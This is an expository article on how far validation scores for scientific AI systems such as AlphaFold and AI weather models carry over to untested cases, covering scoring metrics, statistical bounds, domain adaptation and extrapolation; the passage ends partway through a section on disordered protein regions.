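# Scientific AI outside the cases on which it has been scored

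## How protein and weather models are trained and scored

People trust some scientific AI systems because they have compared many of the systems' outputs with later or independent measurements. These can be called output-validated systems. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and researchers have checked thousands of its predictions against shapes determined by laboratory experiments. Forecasts from AI weather models are checked against the weather that follows.

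Those comparisons cover some kinds of case much more thoroughly than others. Laboratories can solve the shapes of only some proteins, and unprecedented weather makes up a small part of any test year. What does a good record on the scored cases show about cases unlike them, such as stretches of protein with no fixed shape, drug molecules unlike any in the training data, or heat beyond anything on record? The answer matters to anyone who writes or judges a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an output-validated system, the scores supply much of the evidence, so the argument also has to explain why they apply to the cases in which people will rely on the system.

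### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue, and their order is the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a characteristic shape, which strongly influences what the protein can do.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2. The program takes in a protein's sequence and a multiple sequence alignment, which is made by using standard search tools to find the protein's evolutionary relatives and lining up their sequences position by position. The alignment carries information about shape. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together across relatives, they probably touch in the folded protein, where a change in one calls for a matching change in the other. If laboratories have already solved the structures of some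 relatives, the program can also use a few of those structures as templates.

The network's first stage keeps two tables, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of residues, and passes information between them until the pair table encodes how the residues lie relative to each other. The second stage turns that table into a structure. Every residue starts at the same point, and the network shifts and rotates each one into place. The program then feeds the result back through the network several times. It outputs a position in space for every atom heavier than hydrogen and a score from 0 to 100 for each residue, the pLDDT, which estimates how accurate the prediction is there.

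### Comparing a prediction with an experiment

pLDDT is the predicted value of a score called the local distance difference test (lDDT), which researchers can calculate once they have an experimental structure to compare with. *lDDT* (Mariani, Biasini and colleagues, 2013) defines the score. It uses every pair of atoms that belong to different residues and lie within 15 ångströms of each other in the experimental structure. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) Researchers measure the same distances in the prediction and calculate what share of them are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the average of the four shares.

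AlphaFold 2 uses a version of lDDT with one carbon atom per residue. Suppose that a residue has four neighbours, at distances of 5, 8, 10 and 12 ångströms in the experimental structure and 5.3, 8.8, 11.5 and 17 in the prediction. The errors are 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 ångströms, so 25% of the distances are right to within 0.5 ångströms, 50% to within 1, 75% to within 2 and 75% to within 4. The residue's lDDT is the average of these percentages, about 56 on a scale of 0 to 100.

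The test uses only distances between neighbours, so it works without laying one structure on top of the other. A prediction for a protein with two rigid parts can therefore score well even if the parts are at the wrong angle to each other. A useless prediction also scores above zero. When Mariani and colleagues built 200 models with the wrong overall fold, the median score was 20 out of 100.

During training, DeepMind's researchers could calculate the true lDDT of each prediction, and they trained a small part of the network to estimate it. That estimate is the pLDDT. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues explained the two usual cut-offs in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021). When the pLDDT is above 70, the backbone, which runs the length of the chain, is generally correct. When it is above 90, the side chains that stick out from the backbone are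 mostly correct too. In recently solved structures, the first side-chain angle was correct about 80% of the time for residues above 90. Of all the residues in human proteins, 58% had a pLDDT above 70 and 36% had one above 90.

A value below 50 may mean that the region has no stable shape, or that it has one the program lacks the information to find, according to EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a guide from the European institute that hosts AlphaFold's predictions. On solved structures, the estimate tracks the real score fairly well. Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the two, and Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara (2025), in *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning*, measured an average gap of about five points on 530 proteins. It is harder to judge how far to trust the estimate on unfamiliar proteins.

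### What the structures have in common

AlphaFold's training and test structures both come from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*. RCSB PDB (2026), one of the organisations that run the archive, counted 251,806 structures in it as of 1 April 2026. X-ray crystallography, which requires the protein to form a crystal, produced about 81% of them.

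The archive contains only structures that laboratories have managed to determine. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues explain that a laboratory has to produce enough of the protein, purify it and find conditions in which it yields good data, and the attempt can fail at any stage. Failure is more likely for proteins that are large, tend to change shape, lack a stable shape or sit in the cell membrane, and membrane proteins are under-represented in the archive as a result. In 2021 only 35% of human proteins had an entry, many of those entries covered only a fragment of the protein, and experimental structures covered 17% of human residues. This selection affects the program, because Jumper and colleagues trained it to predict the shape in which a protein would most probably appear in the archive.

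AlphaFold's developers trained it on structures released up to 30 April 2018 and tested it on structures released later. From the test set they removed near-duplicates, chains in which the experiment had located fewer than 80 amino acids, chains of more than 1,400 amino acids, and every structure solved by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method that studies proteins in solution. That left 10,795 chains. For the 3,144 of these that had no close match in the training data, the median error in the position of the backbone was 1.46 ångströms, leaving out the 5% of amino acids that fitted worst. AlphaFold became well known for its result in a blind test in 2020, on 87 protein domains (parts that fold independently) whose structures were not yet public. Its median error there was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

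### AlphaFold 3

Proteins in a cell rarely act alone, and drugs work by binding to them. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the program to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. The new network processes the alignment much less than its predecessor did, and it now produces atom positions by diffusion. In training, the researchers added random noise to the true positions of the atoms and trained the network to recover them. To make a prediction, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a structure remains.

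Different noise can lead to a different structure, so AlphaFold 3 generates a range of answers. Each has sharp local detail, even where the network is uncertain about the larger arrangement. But a diffusion model can invent plausible-looking structure in a region that has none. To counter this, Abramson and colleagues added to the training data predictions from an older version of AlphaFold, in which such regions appear as long loose loops. Some invented structure remains, though EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* describes it as rare and usually marked by a very low pLDDT. The review *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* notes that AlphaFold 2 gives one pLDDT value per residue from a single carbon atom, whereas AlphaFold 3 takes all atoms into account.

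The main test for drug-like molecules was PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures of proteins with a small molecule bound to them, all released in 2021 or later. Abramson and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaFold 3 on structures from before October 2019, so that its training data could not include the test structures. They counted a prediction as a success if the molecule lay within 2 ångströms of its true position. AlphaFold 3 succeeded far more often than Vina, a standard program for fitting molecules into proteins, even though Vina was given the experimentally solved protein structure and AlphaFold 3 was not.

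### How an AI model steps the weather forward

Conventional weather models solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. The leading system belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and researchers usually compare AI models with two of its products. HRES is a single high-resolution run that covers the next ten days. It is a deterministic forecast, which gives one value for each place and time. The IFS ensemble, which many papers call ENS, consists of about fifty slightly different runs, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain the forecast is. It is therefore a probabilistic forecast, which gives a range of outcomes and their probabilities.

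An AI model instead learns from a record of past weather, usually ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the past state of the whole atmosphere from the observations of the time. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes a deterministic model from DeepMind that represents the atmosphere on a grid of about a million points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 values for temperature, wind, humidity, pressure and other variables, at the surface and at 37 levels above it. The network receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then takes its own prediction as input and predicts the next six hours. Forty such steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

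The researchers trained the network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, adjusting it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the ERA5 values. They scored single-step predictions at first, and by the end of training they scored chains of twelve steps, which cover three days.

There is no perfect record of the weather to score forecasts against. HRES starts from ECMWF's operational estimate of the atmosphere, which differs slightly from ERA5, so scoring it against ERA5 would show an error even at the start of the forecast. Lam and colleagues therefore scored HRES against HRES-fc0, a reference they built from the starting states of successive HRES forecasts, and scored GraphCast against ERA5. Many later comparisons do the same. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, warn that each reference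 can favour the model paired with it, and that AI models that do well against ERA5 may show no advantage when scored against weather station readings.

### Scoring one forecast and scoring a range

The standard score for a deterministic forecast is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose that on certain days a weather front is equally likely to reach a town, which brings 20 °C, or miss it, which leaves 24 °C. A forecaster who always says 20 is right half the time and 4 degrees out the other half. The squared errors are 0 and 16, their average is 8, and the RMSE is 2.8 degrees. A forecaster who always says 22 is 2 degrees out every time and so has a better RMSE of 2 degrees, even though the temperature is never 22 on those days. Networks trained on squared error also tend towards the average of the possible outcomes, so their weather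 maps grow smoother the further ahead they forecast.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can reward a forecaster for giving both possibilities. For an ensemble it is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the members themselves:

CRPS = mean |xᵢ − y| − ½ mean |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here y is the outcome, xᵢ and xⱼ are ensemble members, and the second average runs over all pairs, including each member with itself. Lower scores are better. If an ensemble has two members, 20 and 24, and the outcome is 20, the distances to the outcome are 0 and 4, which average 2. The distances between members are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which also average 2, and half of that is 1. The CRPS is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, and it would be the same if the outcome were 24. For a single forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of 22 scores 2 in either case.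 CRPS is a proper score, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

In the main comparison of GraphCast with HRES, Lam and colleagues measured the RMSE of both models for the test year 2018. They used 1,380 targets (69 combinations of variable and height, at 20 lead times each), and GraphCast had the lower error on 90% of them. Most of its losses were in the stratosphere, which had the least weight in training. They excluded rain because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases. Since smoother forecasts tend to have lower RMSE, they also compared the models after smoothing each by the amount that helped it most. GraphCast still had the lower error on 88% of targets, so smoothness alone does not explain its advantage.

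GenCast, DeepMind's probabilistic weather model, uses diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does. It starts from noise and refines it into a forecast of the weather twelve hours ahead. Repeating the whole forecast with fresh noise produces another member of the ensemble. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) compared 50 of these members with the 50 members of the IFS ensemble for 2019. GenCast had the better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. The researchers note that these results are not independent, because weather variables depend on one another.

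Other groups' models have since beaten the IFS ensemble too. Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ArchesWeatherGen*, reported that ArchesWeatherGen, a model designed to need less computing, did so on all the main variables of a standard benchmark. DeepMind's *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses GenCast as the baseline for a newer model, FGN. In their 2026 review of 73 studies, Messori and colleagues concluded that AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on most headline scores, but that the evidence on extreme weather is mixed. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that GraphCast and another AI model, Fuxi, had smaller errors than HRES at most lead times across all land temperatures in 2020, but that HRES did better on the temperatures that broke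 records.

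## What a score covers, and why it does not extend by itself

GraphCast had lower error than HRES on 90% of targets, but that figure covers only the weather of 2018 and the variables and heights that the researchers compared. People now use GraphCast to forecast other weather. To judge whether the figure still applies, they need to know how the new cases compare with the ones tested.

### Three boundaries

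A system's scored regime consists of the kinds of case for which people have compared enough outputs with measurements to estimate the error. Its training range consists of the kinds of case, and the values, in the data it learned from. Its region of use consists of the cases in which people will rely on the system. Developers usually take training and test data from the same archive, so the scored regime and the training range tend to overlap, but neither has to contain the other.

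A case outside the training range can still be scored later. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025) that a storm in April 2024 brought Dubai nearly twice as much rain in twelve hours as any storm in the local training data. After the storm, researchers could compare the forecasts with the actual rainfall. But one storm is too few to estimate an error rate for storms this extreme, so the comparison did not score that regime as a whole.

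A model can also learn from data that its score does not cover. GraphCast learned from ERA5's rainfall among other variables, but Lam and colleagues left rain out of their main comparison with HRES. AlphaFold 3 likewise learned from loose loops that an older version of AlphaFold had predicted and nobody had measured.

Even when every variable in a case is ordinary, their combination can be new. During the Dubai storm, the southerly wind and the humidity were both high for the area. The training data had precedents for each, but not for their combination, which carried moisture north. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example. If a collection of pictures shows camels only in deserts, a program that learns from it has no example of a camel anywhere else.

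Every state of the atmosphere is new in some respect, so not every new combination of inputs can be a warning sign. GraphCast's training data contain about 57,000 six-hourly states, each made up of more than 200 million numbers, and no later state will match any of them exactly. A new combination matters if it changes the relationship between the inputs and the right answer, and the inputs alone do not show whether it does.

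For a similar reason, records are an imperfect guide to the training range. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data, while an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record. The same record can also be further from one model's training data than from another's. They counted a day as record-breaking if it passed the extremes of 1979 to 2021. Their small version of GenCast was trained on data that ended in 2018, and WeatherNext 2 on data up to 2021.

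The region of use can change while the system stays the same. For example, a chemist who runs AlphaFold 3 on a new class of molecules enlarges the region of use but not the scored regime.

### How much of the output anyone checks

Some outputs are checked completely before anyone relies on them. When an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a separate program checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows, however unusual it is and however often the system has failed before. People still must check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant, but they do not need a record of the system's past successes to trust the proof.

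Meteorologists can compare any weather forecast with the weather once the date arrives, but by then people have acted on it. To decide whether to trust tomorrow's forecast, they use the errors of earlier forecasts as a sample.

Most predicted protein structures have never been checked against experiment. The public AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predictions, and laboratories have determined structures for well under 1% of those proteins. The checked predictions are not a random sample, because some kinds of protein have structures that are much harder to determine experimentally than others.

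When people check only a sample of the outputs, they have to rely on the score to judge the rest. How well this works depends partly on arithmetic.

### An average can hide a rare kind of case

Take a forecasting system with an RMSE of 1 degree on 99.9% of cases and 10 degrees on the remaining 0.1%. The average squared error over all cases is

0.999 × 1² + 0.001 × 10² = 1.099

and its square root is 1.048. The rare cases are ten times as bad as the others, yet they raise the overall RMSE by only about 5%. Another system with an error of 1.048 degrees on every kind of case would have the same score. Anyone who cares about the rare cases should strongly prefer the second system, but the overall figure gives them no reason to.

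Other averages are less sensitive to rare, large errors than RMSE, which gives large errors extra weight by squaring them. If the errors in the example were all exactly 1 or 10 degrees, the mean absolute error would rise by only 0.9%. A success rate would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if the system failed on every rare case.

Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring the rare cases separately, as Zhang and colleagues did for record-breaking temperatures, but they need enough of these cases to learn something from them.

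### What a run of successes rules out

Let p be the true failure rate of a system on some kind of case. If the cases are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 successes and no failures, the failure rate could still be 1%. After 28 it could be 10%. When n is zero, the left-hand side equals 1 whatever p is, so no failure rate is ruled out, not even 100%.

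One failure weakens the bound, to about 4.7/n. If 299 of 300 cases succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 1.6%.

Dependence between cases can weaken the bound much more. In the data of Van Velthoven and colleagues, only 28 cases of heat exceeded the old records by enough to enter the most extreme group, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. If a model had forecast all 28 correctly but they came from four heatwaves, the number of independent successes would be closer to four, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 53%.

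The bound also applies only to the kind of case that supplied the successes. If a rare kind makes up 0.1% of all cases, a random test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including none of that kind. To collect 300 of them at random, researchers would have to score about 300,000 cases. A long record on ordinary cases therefore gives a tight bound for those cases but may give none for rare ones.

### Reweighting the scores

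The usual guarantees in machine learning depend on results such as Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average over a large random sample is probably close to the average over the population from which it came. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that the inequality does not hold when the sample comes from one population and people want to know about another. If the two populations contain the same kinds of case in different proportions, however, researchers can correct for the difference. The method is called importance weighting:

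average error in use = average over scored cases of w(x) × error(x)

where w(x), the density ratio, is how common case x is in use divided by how common it is among the scored cases.

Suppose 90% of the scored days are mild, with an average error of 1 degree, and 10% are hot, with an average error of 3 degrees. The overall average error is 1.2 degrees. If half the days in the region of use are hot, each mild day gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each hot day gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The reweighted average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 degrees, which is correct for the region of use and required no new measurements.

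The method becomes unreliable when the important cases are scarce. If only one of 1,000 scored days is hot, that day would get a weight of 500 and count as much as the other 999 together, so the estimate would depend heavily on the error of a single forecast. If none of the scored days is hot, the density ratio for hot days divides by zero, and there are no errors on hot days to reweight.

The correction therefore works only under two conditions. Every kind of case in the region of use must have some chance of appearing among the scored cases. The right answer for a given input must also be the same in both groups, as Mohri assumes in the lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning*. The second condition can fail even when there are many scores. If the same weather map now brings hotter days than it did forty years ago, a model's errors on the old days may not match its errors on the new ones,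 however the old errors are weighted.

### A bound on the error in new cases

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with systems that learn from one kind of case and then work on another. A typical example is a spam filter that learned from the e-mail of existing users and now has to sort the e-mail of a new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for systems that give yes-or-no answers. Apart from a term that allows for sampling error and shrinks as the samples grow, it is

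error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½d + λ

Both d and λ depend on the set of classifiers the learning method can choose from. Any two classifiers in the set disagree on some fraction of the old cases and some fraction of the new ones. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs. The term λ is the lowest total of error on the old cases and error on the new cases that any single classifier in the set achieves, so it is small only if one classifier does well on both.

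The proof takes three steps. Let h\* be the classifier with the smallest total error, and let h be the classifier people want to use.

1. On a new case, h can be wrong only if h\* is wrong or the two disagree. The error of h on new cases is therefore at most the error of h\* there plus the rate at which they disagree there.
2. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on new cases is at most ½d higher than on old cases.
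3. On an old case, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement on old cases is therefore at most the sum of their errors there.

These add up to the error of h on old cases, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of the two errors of h\*. If the error on old cases is 2%, ½d is 3% and λ is 1%, the error on new cases could be at most 6%.

Scores on old cases supply the first of these numbers. Researchers can estimate the divergence d from inputs alone by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the divergence. Researchers often have many such inputs because they can, for example, read a protein's sequence without knowing its shape. But λ also depends on the right answers for the new cases.

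Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example that can be worked by hand. The old cases are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is yes for those above −½. The new cases are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is yes for those below 1½. A classifier that answers yes between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes on either set. A popular technique in domain adaptation transforms the inputs until the old and new cases look alike. Here the transformation adds 1 to every old number and subtracts 1 from every new one. Both sets then fill the interval from 0 to 1, and d falls to zero.

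After the transformation, the right answer is yes above ½ for old cases and yes below ½ for new ones. Any answer a classifier gives for a number is therefore right for one set and wrong for the other. Its error rates on the two sets add up to 100%, so λ is 1, and a classifier with a perfect score on the old cases gets every new case wrong.

A small change to the example shows why estimating λ requires the right answers for some new cases or knowledge from elsewhere. If the right answer for the transformed new cases is yes above ½, as it is for the old ones, then λ is zero and the same classifier is perfect on both sets. The old inputs, the old answers, the new inputs and d are the same in both versions of the example, so any calculation that uses only those must give the same result for both. But the error on new cases is 100% in the original version and zero in the changed one.

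Other bounds have the same problem. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) cover several dozen results in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, including some for systems that predict numbers, and most of the bounds contain a term of this kind. They call it "nonestimable" and explain that measuring it usually takes at least some new cases with known answers. They also list five proofs that, when nobody has the answers to new cases, successful adaptation can be impossible under common assumptions.

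Some bounds replace λ with another assumption or quantity. One bound in the survey assumes that the new cases are a mixture of several kinds for which classifiers already have low error, which brings back the conditions for reweighting. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a bound that replaces λ with a cross-domain error, which is how often the correct rule for one set of cases gives wrong answers on the other. Researchers would again have to know the correct rule for the new cases to calculate this error.

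Even a modest number of new scores can help. Ben-David and colleagues also studied classifiers that learn from a weighted mixture of old and new cases. If the new cases carry a share α of the weight, the weighted error differs from the error on new cases by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). When α is 0.9, for example, the unknown λ adds a tenth as much to this bound as it does when α is 0. But the result then depends heavily on the new cases, so there must be enough of them to keep the sampling error small.

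A system may still do well on new cases, because the bound is only an upper limit and the true error may be far below it. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the problems that interest them, because users largely agree on what counts as spam. That reason is sensible, but it comes from knowledge about e-mail, not from the filter's score.

### What neural networks do beyond their data

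A general rule for how neural networks behave on unfamiliar inputs would partly substitute for new scores. Researchers have found several such rules, which apply to different networks and tasks.

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Xu and colleagues proved that in very wide two-layer ReLU networks, the output approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. In their experiments, this happened almost as soon as the input left the training range, in networks of many depths and widths. Outside that range, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs.

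A network trained on y = x² with inputs between −1 and 1 can fit the curve closely in that range. The slope at x = 1 is 2, so if the network continues in a straight line from there, it predicts 5 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9. Its score inside the training range could be almost perfect and would not reveal this error. Xu and colleagues found that networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

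Networks did extrapolate well when the true relationship was itself a straight line, as long as the training data extended in every direction. They failed when one of the inputs never varied in training, or when some inputs were always positive. The design of the network can also help. To find the shortest route through a road network, a program repeatedly adds the length of a road to the distance so far and keeps the smallest total. If the designers build that last step into the network, the network only has to learn addition, which is linear, and it can then handle larger maps than those in training. The designers have to know enough about the problem to choose the right step to build in.

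Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that take images or text as input. Across eight datasets, outputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for a network trained on squared error is the average answer in the training data. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so the fixed numbers that each layer adds dominate the output. There were exceptions, such as images altered to fool the network, and the researchers cannot fully explain when the pattern holds.

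A drift towards the average would be cautious in some tasks and dangerous in others. A network that sorts medical images might become less confident about an unusual image, which could prompt a doctor to look again. A weather model that did the same would forecast temperatures too close to normal on the days when people most needed a warning.

Layer normalisation, a common component of neural networks, rescales the numbers in a layer so that their average is zero and their standard deviation is one. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that without it, very wide networks of a broad class can produce outputs of unlimited size far from some sets of training data. With a single such layer anywhere in the network, the expected output stays within a fixed limit for every input. As they point out, a bounded output need not be correct.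 If the true relationship is a rising straight line, the error of a network that levels off keeps growing as the input increases.

Their experiment on proteins shows how little can be learned from a score inside the training range. Each system used nine physical and chemical features to predict a measure of structural difference, in a dataset of 45,730 examples. They trained each system on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested it on the remaining 10% and on all the larger proteins. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a system that always predicts the average.

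| System | R² on proteins of familiar size | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network with layer normalisation throughout | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network without it | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The three systems are nearly equal on proteins of familiar sizes, with XGBoost slightly ahead, but XGBoost is the worst on larger proteins. Someone who saw only the first column could not have predicted the second, and might have chosen XGBoost. Ziomek and colleagues found a similar split in networks that estimated people's ages from photographs, when the test included an ethnic category absent from training.

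These results do not carry over directly to AlphaFold or GraphCast, because the proofs concern very wide networks with simple designs, and the experiments used small networks or standard image and text models. The results do show that a good fit to the training data does not determine how a network behaves outside that data. Whether its predictions there should follow a straight line, stay constant or level off depends on the protein or the atmosphere.

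### Assumptions that justify extrapolation

Statisticians who extend conclusions beyond their data have to make assumptions, because data alone do not determine a relationship outside the range of the inputs. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) show this in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* and sort the usual assumptions into groups. Researchers may assume that the relationship has a particular formula everywhere, such as a straight line, or that some general property continues, such as the output always rising with the input or repeating at regular intervals. Or they may know the mechanism. Physicists can measure gravity in a laboratory and use the result to plan a rocket launch, because the same law governs both. A drug trial on adults gives a much weaker basis for treating infants, because nobody fully understands how the drug's effects depend on age.

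Pfister and Bühlmann propose an assumption of the second group. In its simplest form, the assumption is that the slope of the relationship outside the observed range stays between the lowest and highest slopes inside it. Suppose a city's electricity demand rises by 1 to 3 units per degree between 20 and 40 °C, and reaches 50 units at 40 °C. Under the assumption, demand is between 52 and 56 units at 42 °C, and between 60 and 80 at 50 °C. The range widens with distance from the data, which fairly reflects users' growing uncertainty. But if air conditioners reach full power at 43 °C and demand stops rising, the true value can fall outside the range.

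Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, relies on a weaker assumption. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that for most familiar distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow a single family of curves. If a value exceeds u, the chance that it also exceeds a higher level x is about

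(1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ sets the scale and γ the shape. Researchers estimate both numbers from moderately extreme values, which they have, and use the curve to calculate the chances of more extreme ones, which they do not. If γ is negative, there is a highest possible value. If it is positive, very large values are relatively common.

Small differences in the shape parameter γ have large effects far from the data. With a threshold of 35 °C and a σ of 2 degrees, the share of days above 35 °C that also exceed 43 °C is 0.03% if γ is −0.2, 1.8% if γ is 0 (when the formula becomes an exponential curve), and 5.3% if γ is 0.2. Yet γ is estimated from only the small part of the data that lies above the threshold. Engelke and colleagues review methods that combine this theory with machine learning to improve predictions of extremes. They regard the theory's assumptions as mild, but agree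 that any guarantee where there are no data requires some assumption.

Noise in the data can sometimes show how a relationship continues beyond the recorded inputs. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) consider relationships in which random variation changes the input before the system responds to it. If the recorded inputs go up to 10 and the variation can add as much as 2, some responses recorded at 10 are really responses to inputs as high as 12. A network that learns the whole distribution of responses, not only their average, can use them to infer how the relationship continues a little past 10. The method works under further assumptions, for example that the response either always rises or always falls as the input increases. If the variation is instead added after the system responds, as measurement error is, the responses recorded at 10 contain no such information about higher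 inputs.

### The transfer claim

In each of these examples, something other than the scores connects the old cases to the new ones: a small λ, a limit on steepness, the shape of a tail or a law of physics. A transfer claim is the claim that performance measured in the scored regime also holds for a stated set of cases outside it. Anyone who quotes a score for such cases makes this claim, even if they do not state it.

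A useful transfer claim specifies the cases and the performance. "AlphaFold works on new proteins" is too vague to support or refute. A more precise claim would be that AlphaFold's median backbone error is also below 2 ångströms for chains of more than 1,400 amino acids, which Jumper and colleagues left out of their test set. Researchers could test that claim on long chains whose structures laboratories have since solved. One reason to doubt it is that long chains have more parts whose relative positions the program could get wrong.

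Claims that a model will work outside the cases on which it has been scored vary widely in strength. Physics-based weather models such as HRES depend on these claims too, since nobody has scored them on heat that has never occurred. But they solve equations of atmospheric motion, and Van Velthoven and colleagues observe that these equations have no special boundary at a historical record. This gives forecasters a mechanistic reason to expect the models to keep working, although scientists have adjusted the models' simplified formulas for processes such as cloud formation to fit past observations. For a network that learned only from past weather, forecasters need a different reason, such as evidence from similar events in other regions.

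New measurements can replace a transfer claim with a score. If laboratories solve 300 structures of a kind on which AlphaFold had not been scored, and its predictions for all of them prove accurate, its failure rate for that kind is probably below 1%, provided that the 300 are independent and representative of the ones people will use. It is much less clear what a score would be for proteins whose structures laboratories cannot solve, or that have no single structure.

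## Disordered protein regions, which have no single correct structure

Some regions of proteins, called disordered regions, move among many shapes without settling into one. Some proteins are entirely disordered. Disordered regions often work by binding to other molecules, and many help control genes or pass signals around the cell.

Disordered regions are common in human proteins. In *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2*, Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues (2023) ran a program that recognises disorder from the sequence, and it classed 32.8% of the residues in human proteins as disordered. A faster program gave 25%, and Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 37% to 50%. More than 60% of human proteins have at least one disordered region longer than 30 residues, so a biologist who looks up a human protein in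 the AlphaFold database will probably find one.

### Why there is nothing to compare a prediction with

lDDT compares distances in a prediction with the same distances in an experimental structure. In a disordered region, those distances keep changing. If two residues are 8 ångströms apart half the time and 14 ångströms apart the other half, no single distance is correct. A complete answer would list the shapes the region takes and the fraction of time it spends in each, which biologists call an ensemble. The protein takes every shape in its ensemble, whereas the members of a weather ensemble are guesses about one outcome.

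Disordered regions rarely crystallise, and cryo-electron microscopy, which combines images of many separate molecules, needs those molecules to take only a few shapes (Quinn and Bent, 2026, *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes*). Researchers often remove disordered regions before the experiment or cannot locate them in the results. AlphaFold's accuracy scores therefore come almost entirely from the parts of proteins that have a stable structure.

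Researchers can still score a program on how well it predicts whether a region is disordered, because other experiments can answer that yes-or-no question. Checking which shapes the region takes, and how often, is much harder. A program can be very good at recognising disorder and still draw a meaningless shape for the disordered region.

### Scoring whether a region is disordered

The reference for the yes-or-no question is DisProt, a database whose curators collect disordered regions from published experiments. It supplies the answers for CAID, the Critical Assessment of protein Intrinsic Disorder, a blind test held every two years. In *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*, Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues (2025) ran 68 programs on proteins whose annotations were not public when the developers built the programs.

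Each program gives every residue a disorder score. The main measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen disordered residue gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordered one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. AlphaFold was not designed for this task, but it estimates its own accuracy at each residue, and a low estimate (called pLDDT) is a good sign of disorder. Using pLDDT this way, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.897 on an earlier CAID test set.

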